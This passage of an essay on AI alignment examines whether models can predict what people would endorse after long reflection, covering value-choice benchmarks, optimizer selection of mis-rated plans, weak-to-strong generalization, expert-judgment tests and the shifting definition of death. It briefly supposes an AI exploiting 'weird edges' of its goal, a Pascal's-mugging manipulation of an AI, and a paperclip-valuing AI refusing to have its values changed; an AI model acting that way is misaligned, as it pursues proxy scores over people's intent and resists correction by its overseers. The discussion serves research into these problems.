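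They also checked that the written options expressed the intended values. When people knew which value a user preferred, they predicted the intended choice 91% of the time. When they knew which value went with which surface feature, they matched each description to the right option 98% of the time.

The nine models averaged 0.30, and all scored below 0.5. The researchers then repeated the test with two changes to the prompt, one asking the models to reason step by step and one explicitly telling them to follow the deeper value.

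| Model, from highest to lowest standard score | Standard prompt | Told to follow the value | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
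| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Larger models did slightly worse overall. The smaller model scored higher in three of five same-family comparisons, and the average difference was 0.07. Explicit instruction raised the overall average only to 0.33. Step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 0.25, perhaps because the surface features often appeared in the models' written reasoning. The score also varied by value. It was highest for tradition (0.51) and universalism (0.42), and lowest for keeping promises and self-improvement.

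Showing a model 40 choices instead of 5 made almost no difference. This is expected because the value and the surface feature are perfectly correlated across the examples, so extra choices don't help the model tell which one matters. The white-lie stories have the same problem if every lie in them is both small and easy to forgive.

The models also tended to make the same choices. Pairs of models agreed on 74% of the questions on average, whereas unrelated answers with the same scores would agree on about 58%. A second model would therefore often repeat the first one's mistake.

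A score below 0.5 doesn't prove that a model reasoned badly. The user's choices fit both explanations, and some people care more about how a tool behaves than about the value behind it. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the choice that follows the value isn't always reasonable. The result with explicit instructions is harder to excuse, because the models were told to follow the value and still mostly followed the surface feature. The models could accurately match values to options when the researchers named the values, so they seem to have trouble inferring a person's values from the choices.

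People might find that difficult too. None of the human checks asked anyone to infer a stranger's priorities from a list of choices, as the models had to, so there is no human score to compare with 0.30. The researchers also say the perfect link is a worst case, since real data would usually contain some family doctors who explain nothing. The models learned only from examples in a prompt, whereas someone building an endorsement predictor would train it on thousands of labels. The researchers leave open whether such training would help.

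All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on the much stronger models of 2026. The newer models may well score higher, particularly when told what to look for. But if the examples fit both explanations, a stronger model can only get better at guessing which one people usually mean.

### Why choosing the top-rated option seeks out errors

Mistakes about rare cases hardly affect a predictor's average score, but they matter far more when an AI uses the predictor to choose what to do.

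Suppose an AI compares 1,000 plans, all equally good with a true value of 0, and carries out the one with the highest predicted approval. For 990 familiar plans, the predictor's errors follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. For the other ten, which are unlike anything in the training data, the standard deviation is 1.

The highest rating among the familiar plans will usually be about 0.32. The AI chooses a familiar plan only if all ten unfamiliar plans are rated below that. Each has about a 63% chance of being rated lower, so the chance that all ten are is 0.63^10, or about 1%. The AI therefore chooses an unfamiliar plan about 99% of the time, although only 1% of the plans are unfamiliar. The chosen plan's rating is about 1.5 on average, which is all error because every plan is worth 0.

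A test on randomly chosen plans would give little warning, because the typical error across all 1,000 plans is only about 0.14, compared with 0.1 for the familiar ones alone. Removing most of the unfamiliar plans wouldn't solve the problem, because a single unfamiliar plan among 990 familiar ones would still be selected more than a third of the time.

The choice of plan makes no difference in this example, because all the plans are equally good. But if one of the familiar plans were truly worth 1, which is ten times the usual error on familiar plans, the AI would choose a worthless unfamiliar plan instead about 82% of the time.

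Stuart Armstrong makes the same argument in words in the first part of *Value generalisation theory of change*. He argues that an AI that tries to do as well as possible on a goal will search the goal's "weird edges", where it can score highly without achieving what people wanted. He connects this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target.

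If the ratings of unfamiliar plans drifted towards the average, those plans would seldom beat the best familiar one, which would give some protection. But an AI that searches through enough plans will also find exceptions whose ratings stay high for no good reason. People who design adversarial inputs search for such exceptions deliberately, and a planner that looks only for high ratings could find them without anyone intending it to.

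### Whether models can learn to extend human values

Armstrong (2026) doesn't expect ordinary training to solve this. In the second part of *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, published in August, he argues that only humans have strong generalization, the ability to handle new situations without losing track of what they are trying to achieve. He thinks current language models probably won't develop it. His main concern is value generalization, extending people's values correctly to situations that are new to both them and the AI.

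He starts from the fact that nobody can define "human suffering" for every possible future, though people know what it means in ordinary life and have some idea how to extend it. An AI that meets something new could ask them, but he argues that asking raises the same difficulty, because the AI has to decide which details people need to hear and what would count as pressuring them. "Do this or your child dies" is certainly pressure, yet parents would want to hear it if it were true and there was no time to explain. They would not want the AI to have let the danger develop so that it could give that warning.

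Armstrong also thinks that getting better at predicting the world won't make an AI better at extending values to new situations. An AI can test its beliefs about the world against what happens and drop concepts that turn out to be useless, as biologists dropped the idea of a special life force. But an AI told to prevent suffering can't drop the concept of suffering just because it has become awkward to apply. It has to work out what the concept should now cover, which it can't settle by observation.

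Armstrong proposes a research programme in three stages. An AI would first learn to recognize when a situation is new in a way that affects people's values, whereas novelty detectors flag any unfamiliar input. Next it would work out which values and concepts apply. Finally it would reach a verdict, then criticize and improve it with people's help. The first stage would be useful even without the others, because an AI that could detect these situations could stop and ask for help.

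He expects the work to make AI more capable as well as safer, and wants it done early, while systems are weaker and easier to control. He favours a company over an academic group, partly because a company can keep dangerous results secret. To limit the influence of profit, an independent ethics board would own the company's inventions and could block their use. He admits that such a board has little power if the staff can leave and continue the work elsewhere.

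One of Armstrong's examples is a test based on the story that Diogenes answered Plato's definition of man as a featherless biped by producing a plucked chicken. Armstrong described a similar scene to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without mentioning a chicken. In it, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing, and a listener seizes "one of his fellows", who is small, pale and a bit stupid, and says that he isn't a real human. Claude defended the fellow's humanity and even brought up Diogenes, but never considered that the fellow might be a chicken. Armstrong concedes that the wording was misleading but says that was the point, since AIs will encounter misleading descriptions in use. Most people would probably also take a "fellow" to be a person, though, so the test reveals little about how humans and models differ.

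Results on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark are evidence against his broader claim about strong generalization. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported earlier in 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, up from the previous record of 7.8%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that let it keep its earlier reasoning from move to move, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the second set-up, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels.

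These scores make it hard to maintain that models can't cope with new situations in general. Armstrong's programme doesn't depend on that claim, and he says that work on values becomes more urgent if models do learn to generalize strongly.

The games have little bearing on his argument about values, because the games have checkable answers. ARC Prize notes that their rules are fixed and their goals definite. A player who wrongly guesses that a key opens a door finds out on the next move. The carer gets no such correction. If the woman calms down when she hears that her husband is at work, the carer learns that the lie comforted her, but not whether people would approve of it after years of thought.

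A company can ask people what they think of the carer's lie and compare their answers with a model's prediction. A model that is good at finding hidden rules, which is the skill the games test, might therefore learn to predict what people would say today about very unfamiliar cases. This would reduce the error from input shift but not the labelling gap.

A more direct reply to Armstrong is that current models already extend human moral judgment well. They were trained on an enormous amount of moral argument and can discuss strange cases in detail. Some people who take this view guess that if you spent a day thinking about how the world should develop, your conclusions would be closer to those of Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, than to those most other people would reach in a day. If they are right, the model's errors over that time are smaller than the ordinary differences between people. Nobody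 seems to have tested this guess.

The guess also covers only a day of thought. Someone can accept it and still expect that after much longer reflection, most people would end up closer to one another than to the model. When people think about something new, they can keep consulting their own reactions, such as sympathy or disgust, many of which are widely shared. A model trained on their verdicts has learned only what verdicts those reactions led to in the past. This may make little difference over a day, but over years of thought each conclusion becomes a starting point for the next, and small differences can grow.

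## Reasoning that goes further than the people who supplied the labels

A model could estimate the outcome of years of thought by guessing where the thinking would end, or by doing the thinking itself. The first is like guessing a restaurant bill from what similar tables usually spend, and the second is like adding up the items. Guessing works only for someone who has seen many bills, but adding works even when the bill is very unusual, as long as the prices are right.

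A model could guess what people would endorse on reflection by learning which kinds of verdict they tend to give up, such as those they give in a hurry or can't defend. That takes examples of finished reflection, and nobody has any of the kind that matters here. The model could instead carry out the reflection itself, which doesn't require such examples. But it would have to find the arguments people would come across and weigh each one as they would, and it can only learn those weights from what people have judged and written so far.

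### Arguments no labeller has met

Suppose none of the people who labelled the white-lie stories had thought of this argument: a compliment is worth something only because friends sometimes withhold it, so every kind lie about a haircut makes honest compliments slightly less valuable for everyone. After thinking it over, people might withdraw their approval of the lie, or they might decide that the harm is too small to matter. The labels would be the same in either case because the argument influenced none of them, which is the identification problem again, here for a single argument.

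The labels may still contain indirect evidence of what people would endorse on reflection. If the stories also covered littering and fare-dodging, the verdicts on those would reflect how much people care about small harms spread over many others. A model could give such harms the same weight when judging compliments, and would then have done a small part of the reflection itself.

Long reflection has many such steps, and each depends on the ones before. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and one wrong step makes the final verdict wrong, it reaches the right verdict about 60% of the time after ten steps and about 8% of the time after fifty. People can recover from some mistakes, because someone who reaches a conclusion that seems absurd can go back and look for the error. A model could do the same if it could predict which conclusions would seem absurd to people who had reflected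 that far.

### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano

In 2016, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, discussed whether an AI can safely rely on predictions of reflective judgment. The exchange began with Yudkowsky's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (2016), a page on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas. The title refers to any feature that a self-modifying AI would choose to keep, whichever version of it the AI started with. Values are the main example. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he knows he would then kill people. An AI that wants only paperclips would likewise refuse to be changed into one that cares about human welfare.

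Yudkowsky contrasts this with ordinary mistakes. An AI that misunderstands general relativity will probably correct itself as it becomes more intelligent, but an AI that wants paperclips won't stop wanting them for that reason. He argues that the same holds for an AI's decision theory, the rule by which it chooses between actions, and for its prior, which is how likely it considers each possibility before it has any evidence. An odd way of handling tiny probabilities could therefore persist however much the AI improves in other ways.

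Christiano agreed that such features don't fix themselves, but he saw two ways to get them right. Developers can work out the correct settings and build them in, or they can build an AI that defers to human judgment, including the judgment people would reach under better conditions. An AI that defers could start with a poor decision theory and later adopt whichever one people would endorse on reflection. Christiano found this second approach more promising, since developers already need the same techniques to make an AI defer to people about values. He also said that nobody had given a convincing example of how it would plausibly go wrong.

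An unsigned reply in the longer copy of the thread on Arbital, almost certainly by Yudkowsky, argues that Christiano has only moved the unsolved problem into "whatever is supposed to be modeling the humans". In its example, a developer who has never heard of Pascal's mugging, a puzzle about tiny chances of enormous benefits, trains a system to predict which actions people approve of, including after a lot of reflection. The system finds that a very compact rule, something like "choose the action with the best total consequences", predicts nearly all of these approvals. The rule works until the system meets an extreme case that nobody thought to include.

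The two also disagreed about what kinds of system they were discussing. The reply suggests that Christiano may have in mind a superintelligence that uses brain scans to predict people's judgments almost perfectly, and a separate mechanism that catches bad predictions in time. Its author worries about weaker systems, which developers would have to rely on before they could trust them, and about mistakes that kill people before anyone notices. Christiano answered that he wasn't imagining superintelligences and felt just as comfortable about existing machine learning systems.

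### A tiny chance of saving a great many lives

Suppose there are two rules for choosing between actions, and every case in the training data involves probabilities above 1%. The first rule multiplies the number of lives an action might save by the probability that it saves them, and chooses the action with the larger result. The second does the same but treats any probability below one in a million as zero.

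| Gamble, compared with saving one life for certain | Rule without a cut-off | Rule with a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of saving 10 lives | 5 against 1: gamble | 5 against 1: gamble |
| 2% chance of saving 30 lives | 0.6 against 1: save the one | 0.6 against 1: save the one |
| One-in-10^12 chance of saving 10^15 lives | 1,000 against 1: gamble | 0 against 1: save the one |

The rules agree on every training case, and a cut-off anywhere between zero and 1% would fit equally well. A learner biased toward simple rules will tend to leave out the cut-off, because including one means learning an extra number without improving any of its predictions.

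If an AI faced the third choice a million times and always gambled, a million people it could have saved would die, and the chance that it had saved anyone at all would be about one in a million. Someone could also create such a case deliberately. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes the puzzle as a deal that seems worthless but the agent accepts anyway. A stranger who wants something from an AI without a cut-off can promise to save lives in return, and if the AI finds the promise too unlikely, the stranger can name a bigger number. This works only if the AI's doubts grow more slowly than the number does.

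Reflection may not favour the cut-off. Suppose ten million people each face a one-in-ten-million risk of death. On average one of them will die, and the chance of at least one death is about 63%. Under the cut-off rule, we ignore the risk completely if we consider each person separately, but take it seriously if we consider the group. The verdict therefore depends on how someone describes the situation, which is hard to defend. People who reject the gamble at first might change their minds after seeing this, and then change them back after thinking about the million deaths, but a label they give today records only their first reaction.

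The example only partly answers Christiano's request for a plausible failure, because it requires a developer who has overlooked Pascal's mugging. The problem is now well known, so a developer could add labelled cases with tiny probabilities, and a language model's training data will include discussions of it. Other extreme cases that nobody has noticed may still cause failures, but no one can give examples of those. Christiano has also argued that people without an AI might handle such surprises about as badly. That is a fair reply when the AI makes one recommendation and people have time to reconsider, but a weaker one when it acts on millions of predictions before anyone looks at them.

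I think what matters most in the exchange is that deferring to a judgment nobody has made still requires predicting it. 

An AI can put off that prediction by asking people, or by choosing actions they could easily undo, but it still has to recognize when a case calls for such caution.

### Asking a language model for the answer

Language models are trained on far more moral argument than any labeller has read, so one could ask them what people would endorse on reflection. Oleg Trott proposes this in *Alignment*, a forum post that suggests giving a very good language model the goal of doing what a chosen person, "having considered this carefully for a while, would have wanted you to do".

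A commenter objects that a model trained only to predict text would produce whatever usually follows its prompt on today's internet. The text that follows the title "Notes From a Prompt Factory" online is fiction about an imaginary factory, so a model that predicts better is more likely to continue the title with fiction. Asking for blueprints for a working fusion power plant has the same problem, since every such document online is invented or wrong. The objection doesn't apply to a proof that there are infinitely many primes, because many people have written correct ones.

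A prompt could, like the fusion blueprints, be the opening of a document that doesn't exist yet, in this case the final report of a commission that has studied kind lies for a hundred years. Documents that begin like this today are science fiction, satire, or essays by people who already favour a conclusion, so a model that predicts text perfectly would write what people now imagine such a commission would find. The report might be intelligent and persuasive, and readers couldn't tell from the text that the study never happened.

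Trott replies that a model also absorbs the knowledge of millions of authors, including knowledge they never wrote down explicitly. The commenter accepts this but points out that the model uses that knowledge to predict the text. The commenter's objection is weaker for today's chatbots, because companies train them further by rewarding good answers, which can move them well away from imitating the internet. But someone or something has to decide which answers are good, and human raters would have to grade the commission's report by how convincing it seems to them now.

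### Learning from a weaker teacher

Researchers have studied a version of this problem since 2023, when Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced weak-to-strong generalization. They trained a more capable model, the student, on labels from a less capable one, the supervisor, to see whether the student would outperform the supervisor. The supervisor stands for humans, and the student for a future AI that knows more than they do. A student trained on today's judgments to predict what people would endorse on reflection would ideally learn what they are trying to get right without copying their mistakes.

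Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe the original procedure. Researchers train a small model on correct answers, use its predictions as labels for a large model, and train a second copy of the large model on correct answers to find out how well it could have done. The result is the share of the gap that the student closes:

> share recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (score with correct answers − supervisor's score)

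The 2023 students often did better than their supervisors but didn't close the gap. Lang and colleagues tried to improve on this by training the student to predict whether it can already answer a question correctly. If so, it learns from its own answer, and otherwise from the supervisor's label, adjusted to fit similar questions. They used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to supervise a much larger model from 2023.

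| Questions | Supervisor | Student, ordinary method | Student, selective method | Student trained on correct answers | Share recovered by selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 64.7% | 77.9% | 83.3% | 93.4% | 65% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 64.9% | 65.9% | 68.6% | 89.9% | 15% |
| Common sense about a passage | 67.2% | 72.0% | 75.1% | 89.7% | 35% |

On the yes-or-no questions, three of the five other published methods that they tried left the student worse than its supervisor.

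Results can be even worse when the supervisor is judging unfamiliar cases, as someone asked about the far future does. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label 19 kinds of distorted photographs. A student trained on those labels with the ordinary method was less accurate than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 kinds.

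Jeon and colleagues' remedy uses several supervisors. The student starts with the cases on which they all agree and learns during training how much to rely on each supervisor. On unfamiliar data, they report improvements of over 30% on the best alternatives, including in a test where supervisors trained to judge helpfulness had to judge harmlessness. Starting with agreed cases makes sense when supervisors make different mistakes. But if everyone today shares a view they would reject on reflection, the student would start with the wrong labels.

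In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to use a supervisor's internal activity to estimate whether its answer is correct, then keep only the most trustworthy labels. In one test, the supervisor solved only about 4% of a set of competition mathematics problems. Training a student on the supervisor's filtered answers to other problems raised the student's score from 18.9% to 26.6%, compared with 27.4% for training on correct answers. In eight general knowledge tests, the filtered labels did as well as correct answers in five and significantly better in one.

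A student can learn a great deal from a poor teacher. But Uzunoğlu and colleagues had to train the filter on questions with known answers, and it became less reliable when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Training such a filter for reflective verdicts would require some examples of present verdicts that reflection had confirmed or overturned.

A more basic problem with the analogy is that a large model has usually read the answers to science questions many times before the experiment begins, so the weak labels only prompt it to use what it knows. It can't have read the results of reflection that nobody has done. Researchers can also look up who is right when a student disagrees with its supervisor about science, but they have no way to look up whether people would endorse a kind lie on reflection, so they can't calculate the share recovered.

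### Predicting experts' judgments of research

A more realistic test would use questions that have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), for example, tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers' judgment counts as the correct answer, so the test measures how well models predict what people endorse after a modest amount of reflection.

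Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers, four for each question, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about after the discussion. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal about 77% of the time.

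The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, and the others did little or no better than chance. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, so it is hard to say which models are better.

Baig and colleagues looked into why the models did so badly. The models, like the researchers, had been told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question. When both proposals responded to the same question, the models' explanations still relied on that criterion 42% of the time. Removing the question improved accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs. Examples of researchers' earlier choices helped some models but not others, and the models often picked up shallow patterns from them, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Fable 5 did better with more reasoning, scoring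 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

The researchers' own judgments were also unstable. Before the discussions, they agreed only 53% of the time. Afterwards, agreement was 68% among strongly confident judgments but 49% across all judgments, so discussion alone didn't increase overall agreement. A transcript analysis attributed 17% of the disagreements to someone misreading a proposal and 23% to different expectations about how techniques or future AIs would behave. One commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either people or models could form a considered opinion in that time.

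The test is therefore a poor guide to what models could do with more time and information. It does show that a model's general ability is weak evidence that it will do well on such a test, since the same models are extremely good at tasks with checkable answers.

### Whether skill at mathematics carries over to philosophy

In mathematics, a computer can check a model's work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions a November 2026 proof by Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

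This kind of checking can let a model reason much further than it could unaided, because errors no longer accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will rarely complete fifty steps without a mistake. If something reliably catches each mistake and lets the model retry that step, the fifty steps take about 53 attempts on average. Nothing similar can check whether people would accept a step in a moral argument after years of thought.

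Some people expect an AI that reasons well about questions with checkable answers to reason well about philosophy too. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs that reason in different ways, such as by giving more or less weight to intuitions or to simple theories. They would test which does best on checkable questions in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then trust that AI's answers to philosophical questions. The blogger also argues that evolution selected humans for reproduction and still produced creatures that can do philosophy.

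The plan has difficulty with differences between AIs that affect only their answers to uncheckable questions. Two AIs could be equally good at mathematics and forecasting while one ignores chances below one in a million when lives are at stake and the other doesn't. Their test scores would be identical, so the developers would have no reason to prefer either. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges a related problem, that good reasoning may only make a person's beliefs more consistent without correcting mistaken starting points. He estimates about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

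The evolutionary argument is also weaker for reflective endorsement than for philosophy in general. Evolution gave humans both the ability to reason and the reactions they reason from, and what they would endorse depends on both. An AI might acquire the ability without the reactions. Bentham's Bulldog replies that models learn many human intuitions from human writing, and current models' answers do reflect the intuition that pointless, intense pain is bad. This reply works well for common intuitions but less well for reactions to arguments that nobody has written about.

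He also gives a reason for predicting endorsement. If moral truth consists of what people would value under ideal conditions, it is a fact about people, which he considers checkable. In principle, someone could create the conditions and see what people conclude, though nobody can do this for a century of reflection.

One commenter on Forethought's newsletter, where the essay appeared, suggests improving the plan by testing the AIs on philosophical questions whose answers people are already confident about. Another replies that this leaves open how to decide which answers are right, and would prefer to ask whether an AI's basic standards of reasoning seem plausible in themselves. Both suggestions would catch some bad reasoners, but both rely on people's present judgment.

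*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how far the skill carries over. It starts from the idea that people can often agree on whether an argument is good even when they disagree about its conclusion. The dataset contains short positions on subjects such as ethics and decision theory, objections to those positions, and experts' ratings of the objections.

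One position in the dataset is that a moral conclusion can be derived from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated the objection's strength at or near zero, because the first premise only describes what someone believes, and the second introduces the "ought". Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9 out of 1. In these 2025 experiments, more capable models generally did better on the dataset, but letting them reason for longer usually didn't help.

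Newer models are considerably better. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) combined a larger version of the dataset with tests of consistency and decision theory. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of about 91, and scores had risen steadily since late 2024. On the part that tests judging arguments, a model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI. The ceiling for that part is about 85 because the experts disagree with each other.

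This supports the view that general progress carries over to philosophical reasoning, but unevenly. At three companies, including Anthropic and Google, the model that leads on many other tests was not the company's best on this index. Opus 5 was close to chance on TASTE.

The index also separates skill at decision theory from preferences between decision theories, which the argument for transfer tends to combine. Fable 5 correctly answered 98% of the decision theory questions that have right answers. Cooper and colleagues leave out of the score another 130 questions in the same set about which decision theory a model favours. Yudkowsky's concern in 2016 was about this second kind of question, where an AI can understand every option perfectly and still keep the one it started with. The consistency test can't settle such preferences either, since an AI could always gamble on tiny chances, or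 never do so, without contradicting itself.

One commenter on the Forethought essay doubts that thinking alone settles such questions for people either. The commenter thinks moral progress usually comes from experience, much as physics advances through new observations. If so, even a model that reasoned perfectly from everything people know today would miss judgments that depend on experiences they haven't had yet.

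## Concepts that split or change meaning

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death*, doctors traditionally checked for a response, breath and a pulse, and presumed that the functions of the brain, heart and lungs were inseparable. A patient whose brain stopped working soon stopped breathing, and the heart stopped soon afterwards. If the heart stopped first, the brain died within minutes. In the 1950s, hospitals began using mechanical ventilators, which could keep a patient's heart beating after a brain injury that had always been fatal before. Nobody had an agreed way to say whether such a patient was alive.

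Suppose someone had trained a model in 1940 on the records of 10,000 dead people and 10,000 living people. Two criteria for death would have fitted all the records.

| Heart | Brain | Verdict by heartbeat | Verdict by brain function | Lasting cases in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating | Working | Alive | Alive | 10,000 |
| Stopped | Not working | Dead | Dead | 10,000 |
| Beating | Not working | Alive | Dead | None |

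Both criteria predict every label with certainty, so by Bayes' rule each record multiplies the odds between them by 1. After 20,000 records, the odds are unchanged. Even if every label is correct, the whole set carries no information about the patient in the last row.

This is the identification problem again, except that the test case did not yet exist. A company can show people the story about the dead husband today and ask for their judgment, but in 1940 nobody could have shown a doctor a patient on a modern ventilator. A doctor who had only ever needed one concept of death may also have had no view about which part of it mattered.

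The records may also leave out the feature that later turns out to matter. A polio patient who is awake but too weak to breathe and a patient whose brain has permanently stopped working can both be on ventilators with a strong pulse. Suppose a ward holds 90 patients of the first kind and 10 of the second. A model given only pulse and breathing must classify all 100 the same way, so if people come to define death by the permanent loss of brain function, it will be wrong about at least 10. More records of pulse and breathing wouldn't help. Someone would have to examine the patients' brains, which is impossible for patients who died long ago.

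### From the Harvard committee to the present dispute

After surgeons started transplanting hearts, people asked whether the donors were already dead or whether removing the heart had killed them, the ethicist Robert Truog recalls in Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018). In early 1968 Henry Beecher, a professor at Harvard Medical School, persuaded its dean to set up a committee on the question.

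The committee's report, *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), proposed a new criterion for death. The patient must not respond even to intense pain, must not move or breathe, even when taken off the ventilator for three minutes, and must have no reflexes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity confirms the diagnosis. Doctors must repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out low body temperature and sedative drugs.

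The committee gave two practical reasons for needing a new definition. Patients in this condition were a burden on their families and on hospitals short of beds, and the old criteria could cause controversy over organs for transplant. Neither reason was a discovery about what death is. Truog says the committee was confident that it could tell when a patient would never wake up, but calling that condition death was a further step.

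The committee said that a missing heartbeat had been "sufficiently accurate" as a sign of death because the brain always died within minutes. On this view, doctors who checked for a heartbeat had been detecting brain death all along. Some philosophers still hold that all death is brain death. Others think that the heart, lungs and brain matter together, and others reject brain criteria altogether. The old records are equally consistent with all three views.

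In 1958 the Supreme Court of Arkansas considered a claim that Hugh and Lucy Smith had died at the same moment in a car accident, although Lucy had lain in a coma for another 17 days. The claimant offered medical evidence that both had lost their "power to will" at once. The court dismissed the claim without hearing the evidence, and took it as settled that someone who is breathing is not dead. A model trained on the verdicts of 1958 would have given the same answer with high confidence, and the judges would have confirmed it. Lucy may have been breathing without help, in which case the 1968 tests for brain death would have counted her as alive too. But under the court's reasoning, no test of the brain could have shown that a breathing person was dead.

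The Harvard committee knew it was departing from the law. It advised doctors to declare the patient dead before switching off the ventilator, because otherwise they would be switching it off on someone who was technically still alive under the law. It expected the law to follow medical opinion without a new statute. In the same week, according to Time, doctors from 28 countries met in Sydney and endorsed tests very similar to the committee's, but could not agree on a precise definition of death. Labellers can likewise agree on nearly every label without agreeing on what the label means.

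The Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1981, a model law for US states, counts people as dead if they have irreversibly lost either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary in the *Hastings Center Report*, explains that the law rested on a scientific belief that the brain keeps the body working as a unit, so the body of a brain-dead patient soon dies as well. That belief turned out to be false, since biological life can continue for years after the diagnosis. Doctors in California declared a girl called Jahi McMath dead in 2013 because of the state of her brain, and doctors in New Jersey declared her dead again in 2018, after her heart and breathing had stopped.

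The phrase "all functions of the entire brain" also caused problems. According to The Hastings Center, about half of patients diagnosed as brain dead still have a working hypothalamus, a small part of the brain that helps control the concentration of urine. A committee began revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act in 2021. One question was whether to replace "irreversible" with "permanent", according to *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022). Scientific American reports that the work stopped in the autumn of 2023 because views about death were too diverse for states to widely adopt any revision. The committee's leaders, Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, describe the work as paused in *By Statute or by Common Law?* (2024).

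Thousands of transplants depend on whether death requires an "irreversible" loss of circulation or only a "permanent" one. Many donors die after their families decide to end life support. Surgeons wait, usually for five minutes after the pulse stops, to make sure that the heart won't restart by itself. A doctor could often still restart it, so the loss isn't strictly irreversible, but it is permanent in the sense that nobody will try. American doctors declared 943 donors dead on circulatory grounds in 2010 and 7,283 in 2024, when they made up 43% of all deceased donors, according to OPTN (2026), the network that runs the country's organ system.

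Another machine has now separated these two ideas. In normothermic regional perfusion, surgeons use a pump to restore blood flow to the donor's organs after the declaration of death, while clamping the vessels that lead to the head. In NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026), the bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross objects that a person counts as dead on circulatory grounds only if nobody will restart the circulation, and the surgeons then restart it. Raymond Lynch, who directs transplantation at the federal agency in charge, replies that the procedure is ethical and, if surgeons do it properly, safe. The clamps are meant to ensure that the donor is also dead by the brain criterion, but OPTN's *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025) reports verified, though extremely rare, cases in which blood reached the brain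 despite them. The first national rules, which take effect on December 6, 2026, require surgeons to cut the vessels as well as clamp them.

Throughout these disputes, nearly everyone has kept the rule that surgeons may take vital organs only from the dead. A model in 1968 could have correctly predicted that people would still endorse this rule in 2026, but it could not have predicted which operations the rule would forbid.

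Some philosophers propose using different definitions of death for organ donation, life insurance and deciding when treatment is futile. The usual objection is that families would then be told that one relative is partly dead, but less dead than another. If people did accept several definitions, each old label of "dead" would have to be split into several labels, and the records lack the information needed to do this.

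### A changed verdict and a changed word

Moral language can change in ways that look alike in a dataset but affect a predictor differently. In *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020) tracked the moral associations of English words in books from 1800 to 1999. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. For each decade, they separately averaged the embeddings of a set of virtue words and a set of vice words, then checked which average a word such as "slavery" was closer to.

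They tested the method by hiding the moral category of each word in those sets and having the model predict it. On text from the 1990s, it separated virtue from vice 90% of the time and picked the right one of ten finer categories 59% of the time. Across eight topics, including divorce and gambling, its results correlated moderately (0.48) with the share of people in a 40-country survey who called each topic acceptable.

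"Slavery" began near the border between virtue and vice and moved towards vice, with a drop around the American Civil War. "Democracy" moved towards virtue and became associated with fairness. An illustration in the paper links democracy in the 1800s with subversion, but a list of fast-changing words links its early use with respect for authority, so the general direction is more reliable than the detail. "Gay" had no particular moral associations for most of the period. It meant something like "spirited" in the 1800s and came to refer to homosexuality only in the 1930s.

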